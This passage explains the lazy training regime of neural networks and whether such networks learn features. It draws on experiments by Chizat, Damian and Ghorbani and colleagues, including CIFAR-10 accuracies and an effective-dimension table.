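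Laziness does not require large width either. Multiplying the output of almost any model by a large enough number makes its training lazy, provided the initial output is zero. Chizat and colleagues demonstrated this with a 50-neuron network trained on 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, labelled by a three-neuron network. The test loss rose with the scale of the initial weights until it reached that of the linearised model. In another experiment, the test loss grew with the width m when the output was multiplied by 1/√m, but stayed near zero when it was multiplied by 1/m.

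Chizat and colleagues also tried image classification with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet reached 91.0 percent test accuracy with ordinary training and 56.7 percent in the lazy regime. VGG-11 reached 89.7 and 61.7 percent. The lazy networks fitted only 55 and 61 percent of the training images, so much of the gap reflects slow optimisation rather than a limit on what the features can express. Chizat and colleagues mention that a specially designed linearised network reached 77.4 percent and random features reached 84.2 percent.

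### Does a lazy network learn features?

Researchers disagree about this, partly because they mean different things by a feature. If a feature is the output of a single neuron, a very wide lazy network learns no features. In the linear example with 10,000 neurons, training changes no neuron's output by more than 0.02 at any input of length 1, while the typical size of an output is 0.7. A neuron that responds to cars after training would have to respond to them before training too.

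A feature may be a combination of many neurons, and some combinations do change. The network's output, for example, changes by 1 at x = β. In a combination with random signs and the same scaling, the neurons' changes mostly cancel, leaving a change of about 0.014.

The kernel determines how well a lazy network learns a second task, and in the limit of infinite width the kernel does not change during training. Training on one task therefore changes only the function the network starts from on the next task. This helps if the two targets are similar. If the second target is the negative of the first, the network starts twice as far from it as a network with zero output would, even though both targets depend on the same inputs.

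After the network of Damian and colleagues has learned the r relevant directions from about d²r examples, it can learn a new polynomial of degree p in the same directions from about r^p examples, whatever the dimension d, by training only its output weights. In their simulation of a cubic target in one direction, networks that had first trained on at least d² examples of another polynomial began to learn from a few new examples, while those that had first trained on d or fewer needed about d³.

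The disagreement extends to practice, where kernels match networks on several simple tasks. Some take this as evidence that feature learning matters little on those tasks, but a kernel can also do well when the data already emphasise the relevant directions.

### Data that make the kernel's task easier

Ghorbani and colleagues study inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. The target depends on r relevant directions, in which each coordinate has variance v, and the other d − r directions have variance 1. The number of examples that a kernel needs then depends on an effective dimension,

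d_eff = max(r, d/v).

Learning a polynomial of degree ℓ takes about d_eff^ℓ examples for any kernel that depends only on the inner product of the inputs and has the required degrees. The table shows the values for d = 1,024 and r = 16, again without constants and logarithms.

| Variance of the relevant directions | Effective dimension | Examples for a quadratic target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
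| 8 | 128 | about 16,000 |
| 64 | 16 | about 260 |

At a variance of 64, the kernel does as well as it would if it were given the 16 directions that matter. The norm bounds for evenly spread inputs are then far too pessimistic. For a network, the smallest error achievable with a given number of neurons does not depend on v, because the neurons can point in the relevant directions at any v. The network's advantage shrinks as v grows and disappears at v = d/r. The theorem about networks covers only what they can represent, but Ghorbani and colleagues also trained networks in this setting. With about a million examples and a fourth-degree target, the networks had much lower errors than random or tangent features with the same number of parameters.

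Ghorbani and colleagues then tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of clothing. On the original images, random features, tangent features, the corresponding infinite-width kernels and a two-layer network with 4,096 neurons all reached similar accuracy. They then added noise to the fine detail of the training and test images, which spread the variance over more directions. As the noise grew, the fixed-feature methods quickly lost accuracy, while the network lost much less.
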